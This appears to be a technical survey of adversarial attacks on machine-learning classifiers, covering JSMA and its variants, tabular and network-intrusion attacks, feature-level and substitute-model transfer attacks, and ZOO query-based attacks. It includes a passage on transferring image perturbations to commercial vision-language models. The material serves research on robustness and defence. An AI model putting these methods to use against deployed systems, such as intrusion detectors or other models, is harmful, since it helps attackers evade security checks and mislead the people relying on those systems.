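| MNIST | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet photograph | 268,203 | 36 billion |

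Carlini and Wagner made an existing implementation of JSMA 50 times faster but still could not run it on ImageNet. They estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations (about 69 billion), which is roughly d². When they dropped the pair search, the success rate fell sharply. They therefore reported a 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet. That figure reflects the computation the search requires and doesn't show whether small sets of vulnerable pixels exist.

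Their own L0 attack shows that such sets exist. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and runs the C&W L2 attack. It then holds the pixel that contributed least to the result at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On Inception-v3 it succeeded on every image, changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels when any wrong class would do and 410 when the target class was chosen at random. Some evolutionary attacks try to change only one pixel.

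The C&W attack also changed fewer pixels on MNIST, with an average of 16 for a random target class, compared with 45 to 56 for JSMA. These JSMA averages are higher than the 32 pixels in the original experiment, probably in part because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of changed pixels and so counted the hard cases as successes. The C&W attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their fast version of JSMA.

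The ImageNet result dates from 2016, and the computation is more practical now. Scoring a pair takes about five operations, so each step needs roughly 200 billion, which a recent GPU can do in about a second or less. The code would have to score the pairs in blocks, because storing a 32-bit number for each would take 144 GB. An attack that changes hundreds of pixels would still need hundreds of these steps.

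### Variants with better scores

JSMA gives equal weight to every class other than the target, including those that are already very unlikely. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects this pixel, although the least likely class would not overtake the target. They attribute the failure of the logit version of JSMA on defensively distilled networks to this flaw, which those networks' large logits make worse.

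*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by multiplying each wrong class's derivative by that class's current probability, so a class with a probability of zero no longer affects the score. This restores the weighting in the cross-entropy gradient. A second version also multiplies the derivatives by the distance between the pixel's value and its maximum, which favors pixels that can increase more. Both versions reach the target class in fewer steps than JSMA, and on CIFAR-10 they ran more than 50 times faster than the C&W L0 attack. The computation per step still grows with d² because both versions search over pairs of pixels. The paper also describes a version that scores single pixels, but it gave worse results.

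*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes an attack that doesn't require choosing a target class. At each step, the attack scores every pair of pixels against every class, and it can raise or lower the pixel values. This gives the attacker more options but multiplies the number of scores by the number of classes.

### Why changing few inputs suits tables

On a table, the pair search takes little compute, and L0 is a more natural measure than on images. Someone who wants to mislead a loan model has to alter real facts or documents, and each altered column means extra work. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) add in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* that the columns have such different scales that the other norms mean little. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that common attacks try to keep a change invisible,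 which has no meaning for data that nobody views as a picture.

But L0 doesn't measure the size of a change. Raising an income by one dollar counts as 1, and so does raising it by a million dollars. Changing a single category can also alter the true class, as with the applicant who becomes unemployed.

#### AJSMA: filtering out invalid changes

Sheatsley and colleagues adapted JSMA to network traffic, where the classifier decides whether a connection is harmless or one of several kinds of attack. Their version, Adaptive JSMA (AJSMA), scores inputs one at a time, without searching over pairs, and considers both raising and lowering each one. This makes more inputs eligible, which improved the success rate.

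The method also learns rules from the training data. The user names a *primary feature*, one that limits the values other features can take. For network traffic this is the protocol, which is TCP, UDP or ICMP. If a value never occurs with a protocol in the training data, the attack treats the combination as forbidden. After each change, it repairs the row if the row breaks a rule. Suppose the best change to a UDP connection is to switch its service to FTP, which occurs only with TCP. The attack then also switches the protocol to TCP, sets every input that TCP does not allow to zero, and limits the rest of the search to inputs that TCP allows. These repairs count towards the L0 distance.

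On NSL-KDD, a standard set of network records with 123 inputs after one-hot encoding, the attack made at least 99% of malicious connections look harmless for most attack types. It changed about 4.2 inputs on average. When Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker control only five randomly chosen inputs, about half of the attempts still succeeded.

The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of about 77%. Before any attack, it had already labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious connections in one test as harmless, and the success rate covers only the other 3,884. The learned rules record which values occur together but not numerical relations, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. A row that obeys them may also describe traffic that is no longer harmful. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a 2021 successor from the same group, which combines PGD with JSMA and uses a logic solver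 to adjust each changed row so that it obeys the learned rules again.

#### Mathov and colleagues: mapping mixed columns to a continuous space

A derivative with respect to a category code has no clear meaning. If 1 stands for "single", 2 for "married" and 3 for "divorced", a small increase from 1 moves towards "married" only because of the numbering. Mathov and colleagues therefore train a neural network that maps each row to a short list of continuous numbers, an *embedding*, in which rows with the same label lie close together. The embedding for one set of loan applications has four numbers. A second, very small network predicts the class from the embedding, and the two networks form a substitute model that the attacker can differentiate.

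At each step, the attack computes the loss gradient of the substitute model and picks the column with the largest derivative, skipping columns it has already picked and those an attacker cannot change, such as a patient's blood type. An optimiser then adjusts the values in all the columns picked so far to try to change the prediction while keeping the row close to the original in the embedding. Finally, the attack moves each value to the nearest valid one for its column. Mathov and colleagues call this a variant of JSMA, but it chooses columns using an ordinary loss gradient, without a Jacobian or a pair search.

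They tested it on 500 rows from each of three datasets. The last column below gives the share of the resulting adversarial examples that also fooled a separate gradient-boosted decision tree model, a common choice for tabular data.

| Data | Columns (unchangeable) | Average columns changed | Success on the substitute | Success on the trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 52 (22) | 2.27 | 98.2% | 38.3% |
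| Intensive-care patients | 126 (81) | 3.51 | 94.4% | 27.0% |
| Airbnb listings | 157 (48) | 5.28 | 99.8% | 14.4% |

The Airbnb model predicts a price, so an attack on it succeeds when the predicted logarithm of the price shifts by more than 0.75. Most adversarial examples changed only one or two columns, but the changes may have been large. In the loan data, the attack changed fewer than one numeric column per row on average, but the numeric changes added up to 6.71. If 6.71 is in rescaled units, where a typical value lies within one or two of the average, such a row would stand out.

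The success rates on trees are well below those on the substitute, though Mathov and colleagues describe them as already high. Someone attacking a real tabular model is more likely to face trees than their own neural network, so the last column is more realistic. Choosing columns by their importance in the target trees raised the three rates to 44%, 36% and 30%, but this requires access to the target model. The validity check covers each column separately, so a row that passes can still have a year of birth later than its year of death.

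## Attacks on internal features, and attacks through a substitute model

FGSM, PGD, C&W and JSMA all change an input to lower the network's score for the correct class or raise its score for a wrong one. An attacker who can read the network's inner layers can instead change the input to disrupt those layers. This is most useful when the attacker cannot see the target model, because a change that disrupts the inner layers of another network often fools the target too.

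### Matching another image's features

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, the image's *representation* at that layer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with two images, a source and a guide. They change the source until its representation at a chosen layer is close to the guide's:

minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

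Here x is the source, g is the guide, and φₖ gives the representation at layer k. No class appears in the objective.

In the toy model, the feature attack can need a larger budget than FGSM to flip the class. Suppose the model has a hidden layer with two values, h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0.5x₃ + 0.2x₄, so that the score is h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. The usual starting point has the representation (0.5, 0.35). The guide is the point (0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5), which has the representation (−0.5, 0.5) and belongs to class 0. With ε = 0.1, the feature attack can reach (0.2, 0.42), which is 30% closer to the guide, but the score is 0.12 and the model still returns class 1. FGSM flips the class with the same budget because it lowers h₂, while the feature attack raises h₂ to match the guide. With ε = 0.2, the feature attack reaches (−0.1, 0.49) and also flips the class.

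Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within fixed limits, here ε either side of the pixel's original value. They usually set ε to 10 brightness levels out of 255 and allowed more only for layers close to the input. Most of their tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its last hidden layer, FC7, which holds 4,096 numbers. They also attacked earlier layers and other networks, including GoogLeNet and versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

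The attack nearly always changed the class, although that was not its objective. In 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, the network never assigned the altered image the source's class, and it assigned the guide's class in 95% of cases. On the other networks, the altered image received the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. At FC7, a budget of 10 levels reduced the distance to the guide's representation to 12% of the original on average. Layers near the input were harder to control, and at the second convolutional layer the same budget left 66% of the distance.

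#### Does the new representation look normal?

Sabour and colleagues checked whether the altered image's representation resembled that of an ordinary image like the guide. They compared the three nearest neighbours of the guide with those of the altered image, leaving out the guide itself. On CaffeNet, all three matched in 71% of pairs and at least two in 95%. They then fitted a probability model to real images near the guide, and the altered image fitted it well. A separate test based on angles between representations gave the same result. Adversarial images computed with Szegedy and colleagues' method, which aims at a class, did not fit the probability model.

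A defence that looks for unusual activity at the attacked layer would therefore find little. Comparing layers might work better, since the altered image's activity in the early layers still resembled the source image's.

The experiments also test the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the attack never reduced the distance below 80% of its original value. With the real network, it reduced the distance to 50% or less once the budget was large enough, even at the second convolutional layer. The attack also worked on CaffeNet with random weights. At FC7 with a budget of 10 levels, 26% of the distance remained. With orthogonal random weights, 12% remained, the same as for the trained network. So part of the vulnerability seems to come from the network's structure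 rather than from what it learned.

The attack was less reliable on small images and hand-drawn characters. On some digits and CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise ε until traces of the guide became visible. The attack also often failed at layer FC7 of a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

#### Access and cost

The attacker needs the weights of every layer up to layer k, and those layers must be differentiable, but the attacker doesn't need access to the later layers. Computing the guide's features takes one forward pass. Each step then takes a forward and a backward pass through the layers up to k. Sabour and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations in one set of tests, which is about 1,000 passes per image, or somewhat more if the solver tries several step lengths. That is five times as many as 100-step PGD and far fewer than a full C&W search. Choosing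 an early layer makes each pass shorter, but the match is worse.

Simpler solvers soon followed. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack that follows the gradient of the same squared distance, in one step or many. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an iterative version in the CleverHans software library, where the user sets the step size, the number of steps and the layer.

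### Why changes to features carry over to other networks

*Transferability* is the tendency of an adversarial example computed on one model to fool another. Every attack through a substitute model depends on it. Sabour and colleagues found that on average 54% of their altered images also fooled the other networks they tested, although those networks usually did not assign them the guide's class.

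Strong gradient attacks often transfer badly to other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on ResNet-50 and tried them on 12 other models, five of them with defences. BIM, the iterative attack without a random start, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, an older network, on only 36.5%. The single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 half as often as BIM did, but it fooled VGG-16 more often, on 54.6% of images. BIM's extra steps fit the change to details of the substitute that other networks do not share.

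Networks trained on similar images do tend to share features in their middle layers, such as textures and parts of objects. One line of attacks therefore changes those features instead of the substitute's output. An early one, called TAP, simply pushes the representation of the altered image away from that of the original, as *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) recounts. But changing all the features without distinction can again lead to a solution that suits only the substitute. *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to weight each feature by its importance:

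λᵢ = ∂L(f(x), y) / ∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is feature i in a middle layer. The attack then changes the image to raise the sum of λᵢhᵢ. It computes the weights λᵢ once, on the original image, because weights recomputed at every step depend more and more on the substitute. Another attack, FIA, averages the weights over several copies of the image with random parts masked out, which makes them less specific to the substitute.

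Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, took this further. Their attack changes the features directly, several times over, in the direction that the importance weights indicate. It then works backwards to find pixels that produce the changed features. Wang and colleagues included it in their benchmark, where every attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, twice the usual white-box budget. The figures are success rates in percent:

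| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 30.3 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 97.9 | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

With momentum, each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps, which makes the path less erratic. Excluding ResNet-50, the model under direct attack, the average transfer rate is about 67% for P2FA and about 33% for BIM with momentum, so the feature-level loss roughly doubles the rate. Transfer is weaker to the vision transformer, which has a very different architecture from ResNet-50.

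BFA, a related feature-level attack, did better than P2FA on average, reaching 71.6%, and results within this family varied widely. Attacks can also transfer without a feature-level loss. OPS, the last attack in the table, transforms the image and adds random changes before computing each gradient, and it outperformed every feature-level method. It needs many gradients per step, but this only takes the attacker more time on their own hardware.

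The success rates count any wrong class, including errors the target would have made on the original photograph. This probably explains why every attack in the table except OPS appears to succeed at about the same rate, between 40% and 44%, against a model trained on adversarial examples.

#### Choosing the substitute

Which substitute to pick is less clear. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarially trained networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones because they rely more on whole objects than on local texture, and changes aimed at whole objects affect more models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this. It ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and takes one substitute from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a substitute's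 robustness and its transfer rate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction.

The two findings are compatible, since the CIFAR-10 experiment compares defended models only with each other. Adversarial training may make a model a better substitute even if further gains in robustness help little. Ten substitutes could also be too few to detect a moderate effect.

### Building a substitute from queries

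All of this assumes that the attacker already has a suitable substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to build one with access only to the target's predicted classes and almost no data:

1. Collect a small set of inputs, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the class of each input.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled set.
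4. For each input, compute the row of the substitute's Jacobian that belongs to the class the target returned. Add λ times the sign of that row to the input, which gives a new input.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and go back to step 2.

If the toy model were the substitute and the target had returned class 1 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a step of λ = 0.1 would give the new input (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). Such steps follow directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the labels of the new inputs give more information about the target's boundaries than the labels of random inputs. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as inputs, and the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

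The data set doubles in each round, so n inputs become n · 2^ρ after ρ rounds, and each input needs one query. With 100 digit images at the start, six rounds take 6,400 queries. To limit this, the attacker can generate new inputs from only a random sample of the set in later rounds. Over ten rounds, this cut the queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on three commercial services that train a model on uploaded data and then return only predictions. They uploaded MNIST, built substitutes, and ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on 10,000 test digits:

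| Service | Starting data | Substitute | Queries | Success on the service's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 test digits | neural network | about 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | neural network | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 test digits | logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 test digits | logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

The substitutes were poor classifiers. The one built from hand-drawn digits got only 67% of the test digits right, yet its adversarial examples transferred nearly as well as those from the other MetaMind substitute, which got 81%. A substitute can be useful without being accurate, as long as it errs in the same directions as the target. Some of the targets were weak too. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which FGSM defeats easily. A change of 0.3 in every pixel is also easy to see.

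After making 6,400 queries to build the substitute, the attacker can compute any number of adversarial examples without further queries. That averages 0.64 queries per digit over the 10,000 test digits, but an attacker who wants only one adversarial example still needs all 6,400.

Hiding the target's gradients does not stop this attack, because the attacker never uses them. FGSM failed on a defensively distilled network when Papernot and colleagues ran it directly, but succeeded when they computed the examples on a substitute. Adversarial training was a more effective defense. A network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 misclassified only 1.31% of the transferred examples made with the same ε.

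The attack took more queries on images with more inputs. Papernot and colleagues used up to 1,000 starting images for colour traffic signs, which have 3,072 inputs instead of 784. Six rounds turned these into 64,000 queries, and the transfer rate was only 64% to 69%. They suggest training models on higher-dimensional inputs to increase the work an attacker must do. Decision trees were also hard to copy. A neural-network substitute agreed with a tree on 63% of MNIST digits, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four types of model they tried.

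Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, describe the substitute attack as needing part of the target's training data, and mention a later method, DaST, that needs none of it. The trackpad experiment shows that a few homemade examples can be enough for the substitute attack, at least for digits.

### What the 2017 ZOO comparison found

Chen and colleagues compared the substitute attack with a query-based attack of their own, ZOO. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which helps the attacker, and ran five rounds starting from 150 images, or about 4,800 queries by the same formula. Building the substitute took 6.16 minutes for MNIST and 7.81 minutes for CIFAR-10. An FGSM attack on it then took a few thousandths of a second. These are the success rates on the target:

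| Attack on the substitute | MNIST, any wrong class | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 40.6% | 7.48% | 76.1% | 11.48% |
| C&W | 33.3% | 26.74% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The same C&W attack succeeded on every image when it had access to the target, so the drop in success comes from the transfer. FGSM did worse than in the MetaMind test despite the larger ε. The targets differed, and the MetaMind model, which was about 95% accurate, may have been easier to fool.

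Making the target predict a chosen class was much harder than causing any error. If FGSM's 40.6% error rate on MNIST were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each would account for about 4.5%, and the targeted rate of 7.48% is not much better. The substitute approximated the location of the target's boundary fairly well, but it was poor at predicting which class was on the other side.

Chen and colleagues report no success rate for a substitute-model attack on ImageNet. They argue that a substitute for Inception-v3 would need to be of comparable size and to train on an enormous number of Jacobian-generated images. They did not measure this, so the missing result suggests that the method was impractical for them, but it does not show that transfer fails on large images.

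### Pretrained substitutes

For photographs, an attacker mostly no longer has to train the substitute, because anyone can download a network already trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues ran their whole benchmark this way. BIM with momentum took ten steps, or about 20 passes, on the ResNet-50 network and needed no queries to any target. An attacker who wants an ordinary classifier to choose any wrong class can therefore skip the 6 to 8 minutes of training and the thousands of queries.

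Targeted attacks have improved too, and the best recent ones resemble the feature attack of Sabour and colleagues. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks commercial models that answer questions about images. The substitutes are three versions of CLIP, a public family of networks that convert images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The attack changes a source image, within an L∞ budget, until CLIP represents it much like a chosen target image and its captions. The attack computes this change without querying the commercial models.

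Earlier attacks of this kind matched only CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues compared how different layers arrange the same 1,000 images and captions. They found that several late layers before the last one match images to text just as well, and that some of these are more like the layers of other models. Their attack therefore uses a block of late layers. Early layers would not help, because images and captions do not yet match there. The attack also switches off random units in CLIP at each step and penalises any change that works on one substitute but not on the others.

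On ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. Two earlier attacks using the same three substitutes succeeded 36.2% and 44.0% of the time. Success means the model's answer fits the target image, which is a looser criterion than making a classifier return one class out of 1,000. Still, the attack reached chosen targets on large commercial systems, while the 2017 method rarely reached a chosen class on small ones. Giving the commercial models more reasoning effort did not reliably protect them. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

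Pretrained substitutes have helped attackers less on tabular data. A bank's loan data has its own columns, so an attacker can rarely download a model that fits them and usually has to build one from queries or similar records. Step 4 would also create rows with fractional values for categories, which a service may refuse to label. The target is often a set of decision trees, the type of model that Papernot and colleagues found hardest to copy.

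## Finite differences: the ZOO attack

Adversarial examples from a substitute model often fail on the target. ZOO avoids this problem by attacking the target directly. ZOO stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means minimising a function using only its values, without derivatives. Chen and colleagues used the C&W attack, which needs a gradient at every step, but estimated that gradient from queries. The attacker needs the probability of every class, so ZOO is a score-based attack.

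### The loss

The C&W loss uses logits, which a black-box attacker cannot see. ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of log Fᵢ(x′) − log F_t(x′), −κ)

Here Fᵢ is the probability of class i and t is the target class. As in C&W, the attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ). When the attack can aim for any wrong class, the loss f is the log-probability of the original class minus that of the most likely other class.

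Chen and colleagues added the logarithm because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, which hides the differences between the others. Bhagoji, He and colleagues give a more exact reason in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term and leaves the difference between the two logits, so ZOO minimises the same function as C&W. If class 1 in the toy model has the logit s and class 0 has a logit of zero, the starting point has a probability of about 0.587 for class 1 and 0.413 for class 0, and the logarithm of their ratio is the score, 0.35.

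### One derivative from two queries

To estimate the derivative for input i, the attacker raises that input by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

The vector eᵢ is 1 for input i and 0 elsewhere. This is the symmetric difference quotient. On the toy scorer at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with h = 0.01, it gives:

| Input | Score after +0.01 | Score after −0.01 | Estimated derivative |
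|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.370 | 0.330 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0.340 | 0.360 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0.355 | 0.345 | 0.5 |
| x₄ | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.2 |

Eight queries are enough to recover all four weights exactly because the model is linear. An attacker could use five queries instead by computing f(x) once and only raising each input, but this is less accurate on a curved function. For example, the derivative of x³ at x = 1 is 3. With h = 0.1, the symmetric estimate is 3.01 and the one-sided estimate is 3.31.

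The same queries also give the curvature, or second derivative, for each input:

∂²f/∂xᵢ² ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)) / h²

Estimating the curvature takes only one more query in total, because f(x) is the same for every input. Newton's method divides the derivative by the curvature to estimate how far away the minimum is. The toy score has no curvature, but the term ‖δ‖² gives the full objective a curvature of 2 in every input. At c = 0.132, the derivative for x₁ is 0.132 × 2 = 0.264, so the Newton step is −0.132. The other three steps are 0.066, −0.033 and −0.013. With nine queries, the attacker has found the smallest L2 change for the toy model. Newton's method doesn't work where the curvature is zero or negative, so ZOO takes an ordinary gradient step there.

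Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 throughout. With a much smaller h, the two losses would become indistinguishable, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. The researchers otherwise worried little about precision, since FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives.

Rounding by the service is a bigger obstacle. If the toy model returned its probabilities to two decimal places, all eight queries at h = 0.0001 would return 0.59 for class 1, and the estimated gradient would be zero. At h = 0.01 the estimate would be about (2.06, −2.06, 0, 0), which has the right signs for two inputs but is zero for the other two. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded an MNIST network's output in the same way, their best attack succeeded on 28% of digits, down from nearly all. They knew of no commercial service that did this, and rounding would inconvenience customers who need exact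 probabilities.

### The count for a large image

A full gradient takes 2d queries, as *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) also states.

| Data | Input dimension d | Queries for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 22 |
| Adult | 105 | 210 |
| MNIST | 784 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| ImageNet photograph in Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 536,406 |

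At 20 milliseconds per query, the 536,406 queries for one gradient step on Inception-v3 take almost three hours when run one after another, and a hundred steps take more than 12 days.

The low counts for the two tables call for some caution because small steps in one-hot columns give invalid rows. A decision tree's output also stays constant between its split points, so the difference between two nearby queries is nearly always zero and the attacker learns nothing from it.

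### How ZOO saves queries

#### Updating 128 inputs at a time

Estimating the full gradient takes half a million queries before the attacker can change any pixel. ZOO uses *coordinate descent* instead. It picks an input at random, estimates its derivative with two queries, changes that input, and picks another. GPUs work most efficiently on batches, so each step handles 128 inputs and takes 256 queries. Because ZOO changes the image after every batch, it can succeed without computing a full gradient.

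Chen and colleagues turned the estimates into changes with either the Newton step or Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Adam keeps a running average of each input's derivative and another of its square, and moves the input by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times a step size. On the first visit to an input, this ratio is 1 or −1 whatever the size of the derivative. With a step size of 0.01 on the toy model, x₁ and x₄ would both fall by 0.01, although x₁ matters ten times as much. On later visits, an input whose derivative keeps the same sign moves further than one whose derivative keeps changing sign. Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and gave smaller changes. An untargeted attack on an MNIST digit took 1.38 minutes with Adam and 2.75 with Newton's method.

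#### Searching a small perturbation and enlarging it

On ImageNet, ZOO searches over a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values instead of all 268,203. It enlarges this perturbation to 299 × 299 × 3 by bilinear interpolation and adds it to the photograph, which keeps its full resolution. ZOO then has 87 times fewer derivatives to estimate, but neighbouring pixels must change together.

In the toy model, suppose x₁ and x₂ must move by the same amount, and so must x₃ and x₄. The attacker then has two derivatives to estimate, 2 − 1 = 1 and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and needs four queries instead of eight. But lowering x₁ now means lowering x₂ too, which works against the attack. The smallest L2 change that flips the class rises from 0.152 to 0.41.

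The small space may contain no adversarial example, so Chen and colleagues enlarge it in stages for difficult images. The attack starts at 32 × 32. When the loss nearly stops falling, the attack continues from the current perturbation, scaled up to 64 × 64 and later to 128 × 128.

#### Choosing important pixels first

Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, so ZOO divides the perturbation into regions and picks inputs from each region with a probability proportional to the largest change found there so far. It updates these probabilities during the attack. At 32 × 32, Chen and colleagues sample all inputs evenly instead. At 128 × 128 there are 49,152 values, and visiting each once takes 384 steps at 128 values per step, so choosing which values to visit matters more.

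### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tried to get 200 images from each dataset misclassified as any wrong class. They also tried to get 100 images from each dataset classified as each of the nine other classes. Because the images are small, the attack used neither the reduced perturbation nor importance sampling. The white-box rows show the C&W attack with access to the network.

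| Test | Attack | Success | Average L2 change | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | C&W | 100% | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| | ZOO | 100% | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, chosen class | C&W | 100% | 2.01 | 0.53 |
| | ZOO | 98.9% | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | C&W | 100% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| | ZOO | 100% | 0.20 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | C&W | 100% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
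| | ZOO | 96.8% | 0.40 | 3.95 |

ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack in success rate and the size of its changes to the images. In the same experiments, the substitute attack failed on most MNIST digits, but it was faster for an attacker with many images, because training the substitute took about as long as four or five ZOO attacks.

The C&W attack's tanh formula for pixel values makes the loss almost flat when a pixel is close to black or white, as most MNIST pixels are. The estimated derivatives vanished on MNIST, so Chen and colleagues clipped the pixel values instead. The tanh formula worked better on CIFAR-10, where few pixels are at the extremes.

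The times come from an NVIDIA K80, a data-centre GPU that was already a few years old in 2017. A current one would be much faster. The times are also a poor guide to how many queries ZOO makes. On MNIST it ran up to 3,000 steps of 256 queries, or 768,000 queries, for each value of the constant c, and it tried up to nine values. The C&W attack ran 1,000 steps, or about 2,000 passes, for each value. ZOO therefore made up to 384 times as many passes but took only about three times as long, probably because the GPU evaluated the small images in large batches. An attacker sending images to a web service at ten per second would need about 21 hours for 768,000 queries.

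CIFAR-10 images have four times as many inputs as MNIST digits, but ZOO's limit on them was only 1,000 steps, or 256,000 queries for each value of c. The changes that fool the CIFAR-10 network are much smaller, so the attack needs fewer steps. The number of queries therefore depends on how vulnerable the model is as well as on the input dimension.

### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested ZOO on 150 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly, and counted any wrong class as a success. The attack searched the 32 × 32 × 3 space for 1,500 steps, with c fixed at 10 because trying several values would have taken too long. It succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, taking about 20 minutes for each on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast consumer GPU of 2017, while the white-box C&W attack succeeded on all of them. ZOO's average L2 change was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37,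 but Chen and colleagues still could not see the difference between the altered images and the originals. They expected more steps to raise the success rate and reduce the L2 change.

The ZOO paper stresses that 1,500 steps of 128 inputs make only 192,000 derivative estimates, fewer than the photograph has inputs. But each estimate takes two queries, so the attack uses about 384,000 queries per image. That is fewer than estimating one full gradient would take, but 192 times the 2,000 forward and backward passes in 1,000 steps of a white-box attack.

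The targeted test used a single photograph, chosen because it was hard. Inception-v3 classified it as a bagel with 97% confidence, and the untargeted attack in the 32 × 32 space had failed on it. The target was "grand piano", to which the model gave a probability of 0.0006%. Chen and colleagues ran 20,000 steps, enlarging the space to 64 × 64 at step 2,000 and to 128 × 128 at step 10,000. This took about 260 minutes and 5.1 million queries. They then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time:

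| Version | First success at step | Final L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 15,227 | 3.43 |
| Without staged enlargement | never | – |
| Without importance sampling | 17,403 | 3.63 |
| Without resetting Adam | 15,227 | 3.48 |

The reset clears Adam's running averages once the attack first succeeds. Until then, the averages track which way to push each pixel to reach the target class, and many are out of date because there are so many inputs. Clearing them lets later updates mainly shrink the change to the image.

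Staged enlargement clearly mattered most here. The model only barely classified the successful image as a piano, with a probability just above 0.6% for "grand piano" and about 0.6% for "bagel". One photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate for targeted attacks on ImageNet, but the query count is in line with the literature. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took millions of queries, whether they used coordinate-wise estimation or substitute models.

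### Later finite-difference attacks

Bhagoji and colleagues use the same difference quotient in a simpler attack. They estimate the full gradient, which requires 2d queries per step, and then apply FGSM or take small repeated sign steps within a fixed L∞ budget.

To reduce the number of queries, they put the inputs into random groups of k, move the inputs in each group together, and give each one the group's average derivative. This takes about 2d/k queries per step. If the toy model's groups are {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, all four estimated derivatives are positive and x₂ moves the wrong way. If the groups at the next step are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}, x₂ moves the right way and only x₄, which hardly matters, moves the wrong way. Much of the error averages out over many steps with new groups.

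Bhagoji and colleagues ran their attacks and ZOO on the same MNIST network, with ε = 0.3 for their own:

| Attack | Queries | Seconds | Success, any wrong class | Success, chosen class | L2 change, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 770,000 | 55.4 | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
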